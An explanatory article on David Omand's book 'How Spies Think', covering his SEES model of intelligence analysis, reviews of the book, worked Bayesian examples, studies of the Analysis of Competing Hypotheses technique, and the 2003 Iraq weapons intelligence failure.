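# David Omand's "How Spies Think" and the SEES model of analytic reasoning

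## What is "How Spies Think", and how was it received?

*How Spies Think: Ten Lessons in Intelligence* is a book about reasoning for general readers by David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. Viking published it on 29 October 2020. Omand explains how intelligence analysts turn incomplete and doubtful information into judgements that ministers and generals can use, and argues that the same habits would help anyone choosing a job, buying a house or deciding what to believe online. The book centres on a four-part model he calls SEES: situational awareness (what is happening), explanation (why), estimation (how it may unfold) and strategic notice (what else may be coming).

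### The author

Omand graduated in economics from Cambridge in 1969 and had a funded place for a doctorate on mathematical modelling under uncertainty. He told the intelligence scholar Damien Van Puyvelde, in *Profiles in Intelligence* (2020), that he woke up one morning, reread his research question and decided to get a job instead. He joined GCHQ, where his final interviewer was Hugh Alexander, a chess master who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

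Most of his later career was in defence. He ran the defence secretary's private office during the Falklands War and was a senior policy official at the Ministry of Defence during the war in Bosnia. He returned to GCHQ as director in 1996–97, then became permanent secretary, the top civil servant, at the Home Office. From 2002 to 2005 he served in the Cabinet Office as the first UK Security and Intelligence Coordinator, a post the government created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In that role he drew up CONTEST, the British counter-terrorism strategy.

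He also spent seven years on the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the body of senior officials that agrees intelligence assessments for ministers. Rodric Braithwaite's *Spectator* review, *Demystifying the world of espionage* (2020), mistakenly calls Omand the committee's chairman. Omand told Van Puyvelde that he rejoined the JIC as coordinator but that it had "a separate chair", through whom assessments reached ministers. Powerbase's *Joint Intelligence Committee* lists Braithwaite himself as chairman for 1992–93, John Scarlett from 2001 to 2004 and William Ehrman after Scarlett.

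The government had a separate chair because Omand was responsible for counter-terrorism policy, and it did not want the same person to make the policy and tell ministers what the intelligence meant. Omand builds much of the book on that division.

### Analysts, not spies

Collecting intelligence means obtaining information, often information that somebody wants to hide, by recruiting an agent, intercepting a call or photographing a coastline. Analysing it means working out what it shows and how far to trust it. On a podcast by Janes, a defence intelligence company, Omand recalled Constance Babington Smith, who interpreted photographs taken by others during the Second World War. Using a stereoscope, she studied a small number of photographs of strange rockets on launchers. The rockets were V-1 flying bombs.

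The title is misleading, because the book is about intelligence analysts. Terry Pattar, who interviewed Omand for Janes, suggested that "How Intelligence Officers Should Think" would be more accurate, with the proviso that they have had the right training. Omand granted that the published title "may be slightly over-the-top". Antony Percy, who writes on the history of British intelligence, had hoped to learn what motivated famous Soviet agents. In Coldspur's *Four Books on MI5*, he guesses that the publicity people "sexed up the title a bit".

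Omand thinks governments have made a version of the same mistake. He told Janes that Britain and the United States have probably over-invested in collection and rely on "quite a narrow base of analysts". He said the analysts had almost no training during his years on the JIC, though he thinks training is now far better. He makes an exception for counter-terrorism and serious crime, where he says agencies have to gather data in bulk and use algorithms to pick out the small part that a person will read.

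Omand sees the purpose of analysis as reducing ignorance. Big Issue North's *Truth and spies* (2020) quotes a passage in which he borrows the Buddhist idea that anger, attachment and ignorance are three poisons of the mind. He writes that ignorance does the most damage, and that anger distorts a person's sense of what is true.

### Why he wrote it

In Recorded Future's podcast interview *A Call to Arms In Favor of Rationality* (2021), Omand said that "almost a state of anger" had also prompted him to write. The cause was how social media had treated the Brexit referendum and then the 2016 American presidential election. He saw a growing number of half-truths, and some outright falsehoods, which he thought widened divisions and set people "at each other's throat". He told Janes that some of this material, but not all, came from Russia.

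Omand says people come to believe false claims in small steps. They come across a claim they would like to be true, and after enough repetition they think it might be. Before long they consider it as good as true and act on it. His example on the Recorded Future podcast was the storming of the US Capitol, which had happened two months earlier.

The book had a second aim from early on. Describing it to Van Puyvelde in late 2019, Omand said that the analysts' way of testing hypotheses would be useful in business too. He also urged sticking to "sound Bayesian reasoning", which means revising the probability of a hypothesis as new evidence comes in. He had nearly finished the book when COVID-19 arrived, but he drew many of the examples in his interviews from the pandemic.

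### Two kinds of thinking in one decision

Omand says that any real decision takes two kinds of thought. One is a dispassionate assessment of the situation and what could be done about it. The other is emotional, and concerns what the person wants from the decision and what they fear. He gave Janes the example of insuring an old car. The law requires him to insure against damage to others. Whether he also pays for comprehensive cover depends partly on facts, namely the odds of a crash and the value of the car, and partly on how much he would mind bearing the loss.

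British government gives factual assessment and policy decisions to different people. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) tries to be impartial about what is going on, and ministers, who are elected and will answer for the result, decide what to do. Omand saw the same arrangement in the pandemic, with scientists modelling the spread of the disease and politicians responding to the mood of the country. He would not want leaders without emotion. "It's the passion that makes us human," he told Janes. But he complains that emotion is now influencing factual judgments, so that what people want determines what they believe is true.

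This separation is harder to maintain than it sounds. Omand himself says that choosing where to look for evidence can bias the picture before any reasoning starts. Percy thinks decision makers can be a problem too. When he was head of strategy at a small software company, he separated facts from assumptions for his colleagues, but found that the chief executive was not keen on having a formal strategy at all, because it might stop her acting on a whim. He suggests a sequel called "How Politicians Think", since a dispassionate assessment is of little use to a decision maker who doesn't want one.

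### The ten lessons

The book has three parts. The first is about ordering one's thoughts, and each of its four lessons belongs to one letter of SEES. In the two podcasts Omand put the first, second and fourth in nearly these words, and explained the third to the same effect:

1. Our knowledge of the world is always fragmentary and incomplete, and sometimes wrong.
2. Facts need explaining.
3. An estimate of what may happen needs a good explanation and stated assumptions, as well as data.
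4. We do not have to be so surprised by surprise.

Part two, "Checking our Reasoning", is about how analysts go wrong. Percy gives the titles of its lessons, and of those in part three:

5. "It is our own demons that are most likely to mislead us." The demons are cognitive biases, the unconscious habits that lead people to see what they expect.
6. "We are all susceptible to obsessive states of mind." Omand's main example is a CIA counterintelligence chief who became convinced of a Soviet master plan.
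7. "Seeing is not always believing: beware manipulation, deception and faking."

Part three, "Making Intelligent Use of Intelligence", deals with opponents, partners and the online world:

8. "Imagine yourself in the shoes of the person on the other side." This is advice for negotiators.
9. "Trustworthiness creates lasting partnerships", whether the partners are intelligence agencies, companies or couples.
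10. "Subversion and sedition are now digital", so people have to learn to live safely online.

An eleventh chapter, on optimism, follows the ten lessons.

### Reviews, prizes and endorsements

Reviewers liked the book. Braithwaite found it "engagingly readable, even though the arguments are complex", and agreed with Omand that the analysts, "boring people working in scruffy offices", matter more than the agents of fact and fiction. Joshua Huminski, who runs national security programmes at a Washington research centre, gave it the warmest review. In Diplomatic Courier in December 2020, he called it probably the finest attempt to fill the gap between spy-skills paperbacks and heavy academic texts, and likely the best book on intelligence analysis. Percy, who used to make five-year forecasts for the technology research firm Gartner, judged it "definitely the best book of the four" he was reviewing.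 He also thought the argument became looser towards the end, and he listed errors and loose phrases, including a reference to Donald Maclean and Klaus Fuchs as Russian spies, when both were British citizens spying for the Soviet Union.

In *How spies think*, a review for the College of Policing, Detective Sergeant Alexander McKend (2023) recommended Omand's book to senior officers for its advice on decisions and to investigators above all for its treatment of cognitive bias.

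Specialists also reviewed the book. Rob Dover (2021), an intelligence scholar, reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement* in *Inside the mirror maze*, and David Anderson reviewed it for *Literary Review*, both together with John Ferris's authorised history of GCHQ. Gill Bennett and John Scarlett (2021) reviewed it in *Book Review*, in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Bennett is a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, and Scarlett chaired the JIC before heading MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

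RUSI was a friendly venue for Omand, who was one of its Distinguished Fellows, as was Scarlett. Omand had discussed the book at a RUSI members' event in November 2020, according to the catalogue entry for Bennett and Scarlett's review. Omand and Scarlett had also worked closely together. While Omand was coordinator, Scarlett answered to him for the efficient running of the JIC but was himself responsible for presenting its assessments to the government. Both sat on the committee in the months before the 2003 Iraq war, when it misjudged Saddam Hussein's weapons.

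Two of the reviewers, Scarlett and Braithwaite, had chaired the committee whose work Omand describes, so they can judge, as few outsiders could, whether he describes it faithfully. But they have no special knowledge of whether his method gives better answers than another method, or whether it helps a reader with no secret intelligence and no staff, and they have some stake in the profession's reputation. Huminski, Percy and McKend never held such posts, and their opinions on those questions are worth at least as much.

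The endorsements on the cover deserve less weight. Penguin's web page for *How Spies Think* (2020) was up by August, two months before publication, and already carried praise from the historians Christopher Andrew and Richard Aldrich and from former ministers and officials. Several knew Omand through work. Jack Straw had been his boss, Richard Wilson was the Cabinet Secretary whose responsibilities for the intelligence agencies passed to Omand in 2002, and Peter Ricketts had chaired the JIC. The page also quotes the *Times Literary Supplement* calling Omand "one of the most able people to have served in British government" since the war. This praises Omand rather than the book, and it cannot come from Dover's review, which was still eight months away.

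Later cover copy, reproduced by the bookseller World of Books, mixes such tributes with lines from the press. One, from the *Financial Times*, calls the book a "thoughtful handbook on the modern business of spookery". Another joins sentences from the beginning and end of Braithwaite's review into a single compliment. Publishers choose these lines to sell books, so they leave out any reservations the reviewers had.

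The book was on the Orwell Foundation's *2021 Political Writing Book prize long list* (2021) and, according to Penguin's page for the paperback, *How Spies Think*, won the Neave Book Prize in 2022.

### Two complaints

Huminski's one serious objection was to Omand's application of his lessons to daily life, which "comes across as forced and unnatural". He would have preferred more cases from intelligence and foreign policy, and suspected that the publisher was behind the everyday examples. But Omand defends them as his own choice. He admitted to Janes that they were "rather corny" and said he used them to show that analysis is "not an esoteric art". They include checking whether a used car is priced like similar models elsewhere and deciding whether to insure a house against fire. In an interview with Thought Economics, he gave the example of a house hunter who ought to find out why one block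 is cheaper than its neighbours, and who may discover that a new freeway is coming.

Omand has the stronger argument, up to a point. He promises that ordinary people can use the method, and a book only about missile crises wouldn't show that they can. But his examples are easier than the problems they stand in for. A car buyer can look up what other cars cost, while an analyst trying to work out a dictator's intentions has nothing comparable to look up. Huminski also gets some support from McKend, for whom it was the history and the stories from Omand's career that enlivened the book.

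McKend thought the book needed enlivening. He describes its "careful, dry prose" and says that Omand "nearly lost me" in an early chapter with a "fiendish-looking equation" for Bayesian logic. Huminski admired the same material and asked how many books manage to make Bayesian mathematics accessible, but even he feared that the book was "almost too smart" for the general public. Huminski works in national security and already knew the academic literature on analysis. McKend is much closer to the practical non-specialist Omand says he is writing for, so his difficulty is better evidence of how well the book serves its intended readers.

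The reviewer for Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, called *How Spies Think* "a pretty good book" but doubted that reading it would be enough. The reviewer argued that someone who did not learn to think analytically as a child would also need a lot of practice and a teacher to point out their mistakes.

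## How does the SEES model work?

The first three steps of SEES, situational awareness, explanation and estimation, build on one another, because an analyst needs facts before explaining them and an explanation before projecting events forward. The fourth step, strategic notice, instead involves "starting with the future and trying to work back to the present", as Omand described it in an interview for OODA Loop's *Omand and Medina on Disinformation, Cognitive Bias, Cognitive Traps and Decision-making*.

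### Situational awareness

The typical error here is to mistake the information one happens to have for the whole picture. Omand's example is the internet filter bubble, where people see only material that fits their view of the world. Rumour and deception can also distort the picture.

Carmen Medina, who held senior posts in analysis at the CIA, told OODA Loop the old joke about a drunk who looks for his car keys under a streetlight because he can't see anywhere else. She suggests asking what percentage of reality the available information represents. Any answer will be a guess, but asking reminds an analyst that something is missing.

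### Explanation

Omand explains the second step with a court case. Someone has thrown a bottle at a police patrol, and a young man's fingerprints are on the fragments. The prosecutor says this proves his guilt. The defence lawyer replies that somebody in a passing crowd took the bottle from a recycling box outside the young man's house. Both accounts fit the fingerprints. It is a mistake to settle on one explanation when another fits the same facts just as well.

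Omand's example from international affairs is NotPetya, a cyberattack that he says cost global business over $10 billion and nearly destroyed the shipping company Maersk. He thinks the Russians probably launched it through tax software to target Ukrainian companies, and it then spread further than they intended. He says the response would have been quite different if analysts had concluded that Russia was deliberately sabotaging global capitalism. The damage was the same under either explanation, so governments could not use its size to determine which was right.

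### Bayes' theorem and the bottle

Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H|E) is its probability afterwards. P(E|H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

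The following numbers for the bottle case are invented. Suppose the court starts with a probability of 0.5 that the accused threw the bottle. If he did, the chance of finding his fingerprints on it is 0.9. If somebody else took it from his recycling and threw it, the chance is also 0.9, because he would still have handled it. The overall chance of finding them, P(E), is therefore 0.9. Bayes' theorem gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.5, so the fingerprints, the prosecutor's best evidence, leave the probability unchanged.

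Now a neighbour testifies that the accused was indoors at the time. Suppose the chance of hearing such testimony is 0.1 if he threw the bottle and 0.6 if he didn't. P(E) is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.35. The probability that he threw it falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14.

The result depends heavily on those two guesses. If the witness were his mother, who might well say he was indoors even if he wasn't, the figures might be 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of guilt would then fall only to about 0.45. To use the theorem, the analyst has to estimate these numbers, and so has to consider how likely the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were wrong.

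### The explanation with the least evidence against it

Omand also offers a simpler rule, which is to test rival explanations against the data and choose the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Anyone who looks hard enough can find support for an argument, however crazy, and he says conspiracy theories thrive on this. He told OODA Loop that "one solid piece of contrary evidence" should be enough to show an open-minded person that an explanation is inadequate.

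In the bottle case the rule and the theorem agree. The fingerprints fit both stories, so they don't favour either, while the neighbour's testimony counts against guilt. The rule and the theorem generally agree when the explanations start about equally likely, the supporting evidence fits all of them equally well, and the contrary items are about equally strong. They also agree when one explanation makes an observed fact impossible, because P(E|H) is then zero and no supporting evidence can raise the probability of that explanation above zero.

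Simply counting the contrary items can mislead an analyst. Suppose the probability of guilt starts at 0.5 again and, with invented numbers as before, two facts count weakly against guilt: the accused dislikes protests and had an early shift the next morning. Each has a probability of 0.4 if he threw the bottle and 0.5 if he didn't. One fact counts strongly against innocence: a camera filmed the thrower in a jacket just like his, which has a probability of 0.5 if he did it and 0.05 if he didn't. Two facts count against guilt and one against innocence, so the rule favours innocence. But if the three facts are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of guilt at about 0.86.

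Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a technique devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, uses the same rule and has the same weakness. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and then adds up only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example in which one hypothesis has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, while its rival has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. The rival ranks higher under ACH because its total is −1 rather than −2, although almost nothing supports it.

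Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule rests on a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence analysts usually deal with particular claims, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report can seldom refute one of those, because the report may be mistaken or a deception. Omand's advice therefore depends mostly on the item being "solid", and working out whether it is solid is often the hard part.

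### Does the rule improve judgements?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. Half had a half-day's training in ACH and then used it on a puzzle, while the other half used any method they liked.

In the puzzle, analysts had to work out which of four tribes in a fictional region a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts had twelve facts about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. Conda is the best answer under Bayes' theorem, with a probability of 46%. It was chosen by 36% of analysts in the ACH group and 33% in the other group, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

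The correct answer depends on the tribes' sizes. The twelve facts alone slightly favour Acanda, at 36% to Conda's 33%, and Conda is the most likely tribe only because there are so few Acanda. ACH has no step for including these starting probabilities, and only 12% of the ACH group used them, compared with 52% of the others. Counting the facts against each tribe does not single out Conda either. If a fact counts against a tribe when fewer than half its members would match it, Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five each.

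Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group relied on contrary evidence alone, as the technique requires. Most weighed evidence on both sides. So the trial is better evidence about training people in ACH than about how well the rule works when people follow it exactly. Britain's defence ministry had also departed from the technique. Dhami and colleagues note that in its 2013 handbook, the ministry tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and then add up the scores. Bayes' theorem uses the same likelihoods but multiplies them.

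Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave afterwards, so their paper is a second analysis of one experiment. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers would have produced an error of 0.33. The analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this didn't make their answers more accurate.

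Simple arithmetic improved accuracy far more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1, then averaged them across all 50 people, and the error fell by 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out noise, which would happen even with random answers.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH with vaguer evidence, which partly answers the objection that real analysts never get exact percentages from a source they know to be truthful. In the study, 227 Canadian graduates recruited online judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, based on a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and two informants of differing reliability. ACH again gave no advantage. When the researchers presented the same case with the two sides swapped, people using ACH were slightly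 less consistent than the others, with an average discrepancy of 0.22 against 0.18, though this difference also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, the participants were not analysts, and they were introduced to ACH with a single slide.

Omand's rule is a useful reminder to look for contrary evidence, but there is little support for using it to add up the evidence. Where it conflicts with the Bayesian reasoning he also recommends, the Bayesian answer is better. The experiments tested one technique for the explanation step, and no participant used SEES, so they can't show whether its four steps together lead to better judgements.

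### Estimation

With facts and a sound explanation, an analyst can estimate what may happen next, mainly in the short term. Omand's example is COVID-19 modelling. Scientists had data on infections and a model of how the disease spread, and could estimate the effect of a given restriction, but they had to assume how far the public would comply.

The typical error at this stage is a wrong assumption, particularly an unstated one. Omand wants modellers to publish their assumptions and be prepared to argue about them. A minister who doubts that people will stay at home can then ask for the model to be rerun with lower compliance, without challenging the epidemiology.

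A wrong explanation does as much damage. In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Omand gives the example of an adversary massing its forces. The forces may be there to intimidate or to attack, and the estimate of what will happen in the coming weeks depends on which.

Analysts then have to convey the estimate to their customer, the minister or commander who will use it. Britain's official scale for this is the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s. The table compares the current yardstick, from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), with the American scale. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies.

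| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
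| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges to avoid "a false impression of accuracy" (Defence Intelligence, 2023). According to Huminski's review in Diplomatic Courier, Omand's book says the gaps also prevent disputes between analysts over what "around 20%" means. On the American scale, 20% is the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so two people who agree on the number could choose different words.

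Because of the gaps in the British scale, some probabilities have no term. In the bottle case, the accused ends up "highly unlikely" to have thrown it, at 0.14, but the scale has no term for the 0.5 at which he started. An American analyst could call that a "roughly even chance". A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which could confuse allies who share reports.

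British analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound its basis is. An event can be "likely" with low confidence if the sources are thin or the situation is changing fast. ODNI forbids its analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

An official probability scale helps only if analysts use it. ODNI approved a revised version of its standards in June 2023, but a former American analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that a "tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the framework. This is one person's recollection. The analyst would replace the scale's seven ranges with four.

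### Strategic notice

Analysts who concentrate on estimates can miss developments that don't follow from current trends. Omand told OODA Loop that something completely unexpected then "comes and hits you on the back of the head". His safeguard is strategic notice, in which the analyst imagines a future development, asks what trouble or opportunity it would bring, and works back to what would be worth doing now.

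Omand asks listeners to suppose that China is the first to build a large-scale quantum computer. Such a computer could break the public-key encryption that protects internet communications and large financial transfers. Paying for quantum-resistant algorithms beforehand makes sense even if nobody knows when, or whether, this will happen. GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, were working on these algorithms when Omand spoke in 2021.

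Governments can afford to prepare for only a small fraction of imaginable futures. Omand suggests roughly estimating how often an event occurs, such as once in a hundred years, and taking sensible precautions. This works for earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, whose frequency can be estimated from past records, but is less helpful for a new technology, which has no such record.

The pandemic shows that strategic notice does not guarantee preparation. Omand says the British and American governments both had strategic notice of a pandemic, but "probably we did not do enough to prepare". Vaccines were the exception. He told Recorded Future that workable vaccines arrived within a year because, after SARS and other outbreaks, the biotech industry had worked with regulators on ways to speed up vaccine development.

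Medina describes one reason officials may hold back, which she calls the paradox of warning. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the harm, people will say the warning was wrong. An official who spends money on preparation therefore risks looking foolish if the preparation works.

Omand's remedy is partly organisational. In the question session transcribed in *Book Launch* (2020), he said that most of the information about long-term risks is public, and that academics and think tanks will often spot them first. He still wants someone inside government, perhaps the Joint Intelligence Committee, to work out what those risks would mean for national security. He would also put the people who study natural hazards in a room next to those who study hostile states. This might improve the warning, but a minister would still have to pay for the preparations.

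Omand returns to explanation in his Centrum Balticum article, written after Britain's 2025 defence review, and identifies it as one of the stages most likely to fail. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli military intelligence is said to have had indications of an attack, including a plan for one and signs of training and reconnaissance. Senior officers appear to have explained these away because they had judged that Hamas had neither the ability nor the intention to mount a major attack. Omand concludes that contingency planners should prepare for the reasonable worst case even when analysts think it unlikely, and that strategic notice should complement assessment for the same reason.

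On his account, though, the Israelis already had the plan, which is better than most strategic notice. They were unwilling to believe it, and a separate unit imagining possible futures would have had to persuade the same senior officers. Its best chance of helping would have been to get precautions in place before anyone had to decide whether a particular plan was genuine.

### How new is SEES?

The first three steps closely resemble an older model from research on pilots. According to *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* (2015), a review of that research, Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A fighter pilot has to notice what is there, understand what it means for their goals, and project what will or might happen next. These levels correspond to Omand's situational awareness, explanation and estimation, though Endsley's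 term "situation awareness" covers all three levels and not just the first.

Endsley's model describes what a person grasps from moment to moment while flying, whereas Omand's is for analysts who have time to compare explanations and are writing for somebody else. An opponent may also be trying to fool these analysts, so explanation plays a larger part in Omand's model and includes working out motives.

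Strategic notice is the clearest addition, though safety research has a similar idea. The 2015 review describes the problem of "requisite imagination", the ability to consider a situation before it has occurred. Omand's contribution is mostly in how he arranges the ideas. By making strategic notice a separate product, he gives analysts a reason to write about something they can't call likely.

### Can AI do the explaining?

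Omand told OODA Loop in 2021 that facts by themselves are "dumb even with the best artificial intelligence", because data needs explaining. He was thinking of AI largely as a way to sift data. At the book's launch he said there was more satellite and drone imagery than any number of analysts could look at. A program could search it and flag, for instance, that a 4x4 had turned up at a farmhouse once associated with a criminal group, and a person would then find out why.

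*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay on training, distinguishes that kind of help, which speeds up work analysts could in principle do themselves, from newer tools that find patterns no analyst would have found. The newer tools' results are harder to check because there may be no human version to compare them with. According to the essay, AI cannot yet determine what its outputs mean to the people using them, and it may have little relevant data for the many intelligence questions that concern events with few or no precedents.

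The former analyst in The Cipher Brief would use a language model for more than sifting. It would read the same reports as the analysts and give its own probability, which they would compare with theirs. When asked about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, ChatGPT answered "possible", which meant 30–50% on the writer's proposed scale. We can't judge its accuracy from one answer, and the essay on training makes an argument but doesn't test it.

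Omand's remark still holds for the data, since fingerprints on a bottle need explaining whether a person or a machine examines them. But it is a weaker reason to think a person must supply the explanation, now that a language model can propose several and estimate the probability of each. Like an analyst's probabilities, the model's need to be recorded and compared with what happens.

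## Why do analysts and decision makers go wrong, and do the book's remedies work?

Omand's main example of how analysts mislead themselves is a failure in which he took part.

### The biases

McKend picks out these biases from the book, among others:

- **Confirmation bias:** looking for information that fits the explanation you already prefer.
- **Disconfirmation bias:** fiercely scrutinising whatever doesn't fit your view, while letting through whatever does.
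- **Mirror imaging:** assuming that an opponent will treat the facts as you would.
- **Transferred judgement:** assuming that other people will assess a situation as you do.
- **Perseveration:** sticking to a first assessment as the evidence against it mounts.

Mirror imaging and transferred judgement overlap a good deal. Inverse's *You need to start thinking like a spy* illustrates mirror imaging with a person on a first date who presumes that the other feels the same way. For transferred judgement, Omand describes a customer who assumes that a used-car salesman shares the customer's objective.

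The JIC made both mistakes in 1968, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee*. Military manoeuvres had brought more than 25,000 troops into Czechoslovakia before the Soviet invasion that August, but the JIC thought Soviet intervention unlikely. It had no direct intelligence on Moscow's intentions, so it relied on its own logic.

Omand told Janes that bias acts on individuals, groups and institutions. Individuals have preconceptions. Groups fall into groupthink, where members stop arguing with one another, perhaps because they fear a dominant boss. Rival agencies may refuse to concede a point.

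### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, after telling the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators found no significant stocks. Omand had joined the Joint Intelligence Committee the previous September, and he included himself in the blame when he told Janes, "We all fell into those traps."

Readers can check his account against the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review after its chairman. The committee had some ties to the people it was examining, since it thanks Omand for providing its offices and support staff. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) covered the same subject at greater length.

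Omand says analysts assumed the worst when reports were ambiguous. The Butler committee found the same tendency in the JIC's work on chemical and biological weapons. In September 2002, for example, an informant described mobile fermentation equipment, supposedly for making a protein supplement for animals and people. The informant was suspicious of its real purpose but did not connect it with biological warfare. By late October the JIC was writing of "confirmed intelligence" that Iraq had built mobile plants for biological weapons.

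The informant seemed to confirm a story from an Iraqi refugee codenamed "Curveball". He matches the committee's description of a refugee whose reports reached London through an allied intelligence service from 2000. This source described six mobile plants, and later seven. MI6 could not question him until after the war, when it found that the allied service's reports had omitted significant detail. It also concluded that the plants would have produced a short-lived slurry, making them unsuitable for building up a stockpile.

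Omand told Janes that Curveball was deliberately misleading. The committee was more charitable, and attributed the need to withdraw a key part of the reporting to misunderstandings. But its view of the sources was an early one. It published its findings in July 2004, and according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, MI6 withdrew a significant proportion of the intelligence behind the JIC's assessments that September.

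The third mistake concerned evidence that should have existed but didn't. Omand told Recorded Future that when he and his colleagues noticed such gaps, they tended to attribute them to Saddam's deception. The Butler committee's findings again support him. United Nations inspectors carried out 731 inspections in just under four months. Britain had given them leads to 19 sites, of which they examined nine, at least in part. They found material relevant to banned programmes at two (some missile engines, and nuclear documents from 1991). The committee was surprised that nobody in London formally re-evaluated the intelligence. Officials presumed that it was right and blamed the lack of finds on Iraqi concealment and weak inspectors.

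Some invented numbers make the mistake clearer. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, but thinks that if it does, any site the inspectors visit has an 80% chance of looking clean because Saddam is good at hiding things. If there are no weapons, every site will look clean. By Bayes' theorem, one clean site lowers the probability of weapons only to 88%, but ten lower it to 49% if the results are independent. An analyst who explains away each result separately misses their combined effect. The fall would be smaller if a single concealment plan protected all the sites, but somebody would have had to make and defend that argument.

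The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor policymakers examined the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have weapons of mass destruction. They took Iraq's denials as further evidence of a strategy of denial.

Their original belief was reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors were astonished by how much he had. Hans Blix, who led the later inspections, wrote of his own gut feeling that Iraq still had prohibited items. The bias was in how little they changed their belief during the inspections.

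### What psychology leaves out

Omand's explanation is largely psychological, but the Butler committee found other causes that clearer thinking by analysts could not have removed. MI6 had five main sources on Iraq's weapons. After the war it withdrew the reports of one and had serious doubts about important reporting from another. A third was reliable on some matters but on others repeated what he had heard from his circle. The other two were still considered reliable, and their reports had been less worrying than the rest.

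After budget cuts in the mid-1990s, MI6 merged the staff who checked sources into the teams that ran those sources. One witness said this put the checkers under team leaders who needed results, and that their posts increasingly went to junior officers. Secrecy rules also kept an important report from the Defence Intelligence experts who could best have judged it. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003. Even an unbiased analyst would have been working from bad reports, without knowing enough about the informants to distrust them.

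There is also some doubt about how far the analysts were trying to please their bosses. In his review, also published in The Spectator Australia as *Secret understanding* (2020), Braithwaite says Omand calls the trap "consensual hallucination". He describes it as the instinct to believe what one's group believes and to tell one's bosses what they want to hear, and says it shaped the advice given to Tony Blair and George W. Bush. The Butler committee supports the point about group belief, but it found no evidence that the policy concerns of the JIC's senior officials had pulled its judgements in any direction.

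The committee thought much better of the JIC's work on Iraq's nuclear capabilities, which it called "thorough, balanced and measured". Those assessments considered alternative hypotheses and admitted earlier errors, while the chemical and biological assessments gave less attention to alternatives. This contrast is the best evidence in the Iraq case for Omand's advice, because the JIC was assessing the same country each time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because much of the equipment for chemical and biological weapons has civilian uses and a government can hide such programmes more easily than nuclear ones.

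### Angleton and Wright

James Angleton was the CIA counterintelligence chief in Omand's sixth lesson, on obsessive states of mind. He had good reason to worry, because Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean and Kim Philby had spied for Moscow from inside the British establishment. But his belief in a Soviet master plan led him to suspect that defectors were plants sent to distract the West from it. He believed one defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn. According to the CIA's *Of Moles and Molehunters*, Angleton kept citing Golitsyn's evidence to try to show that his successors had been negligent.

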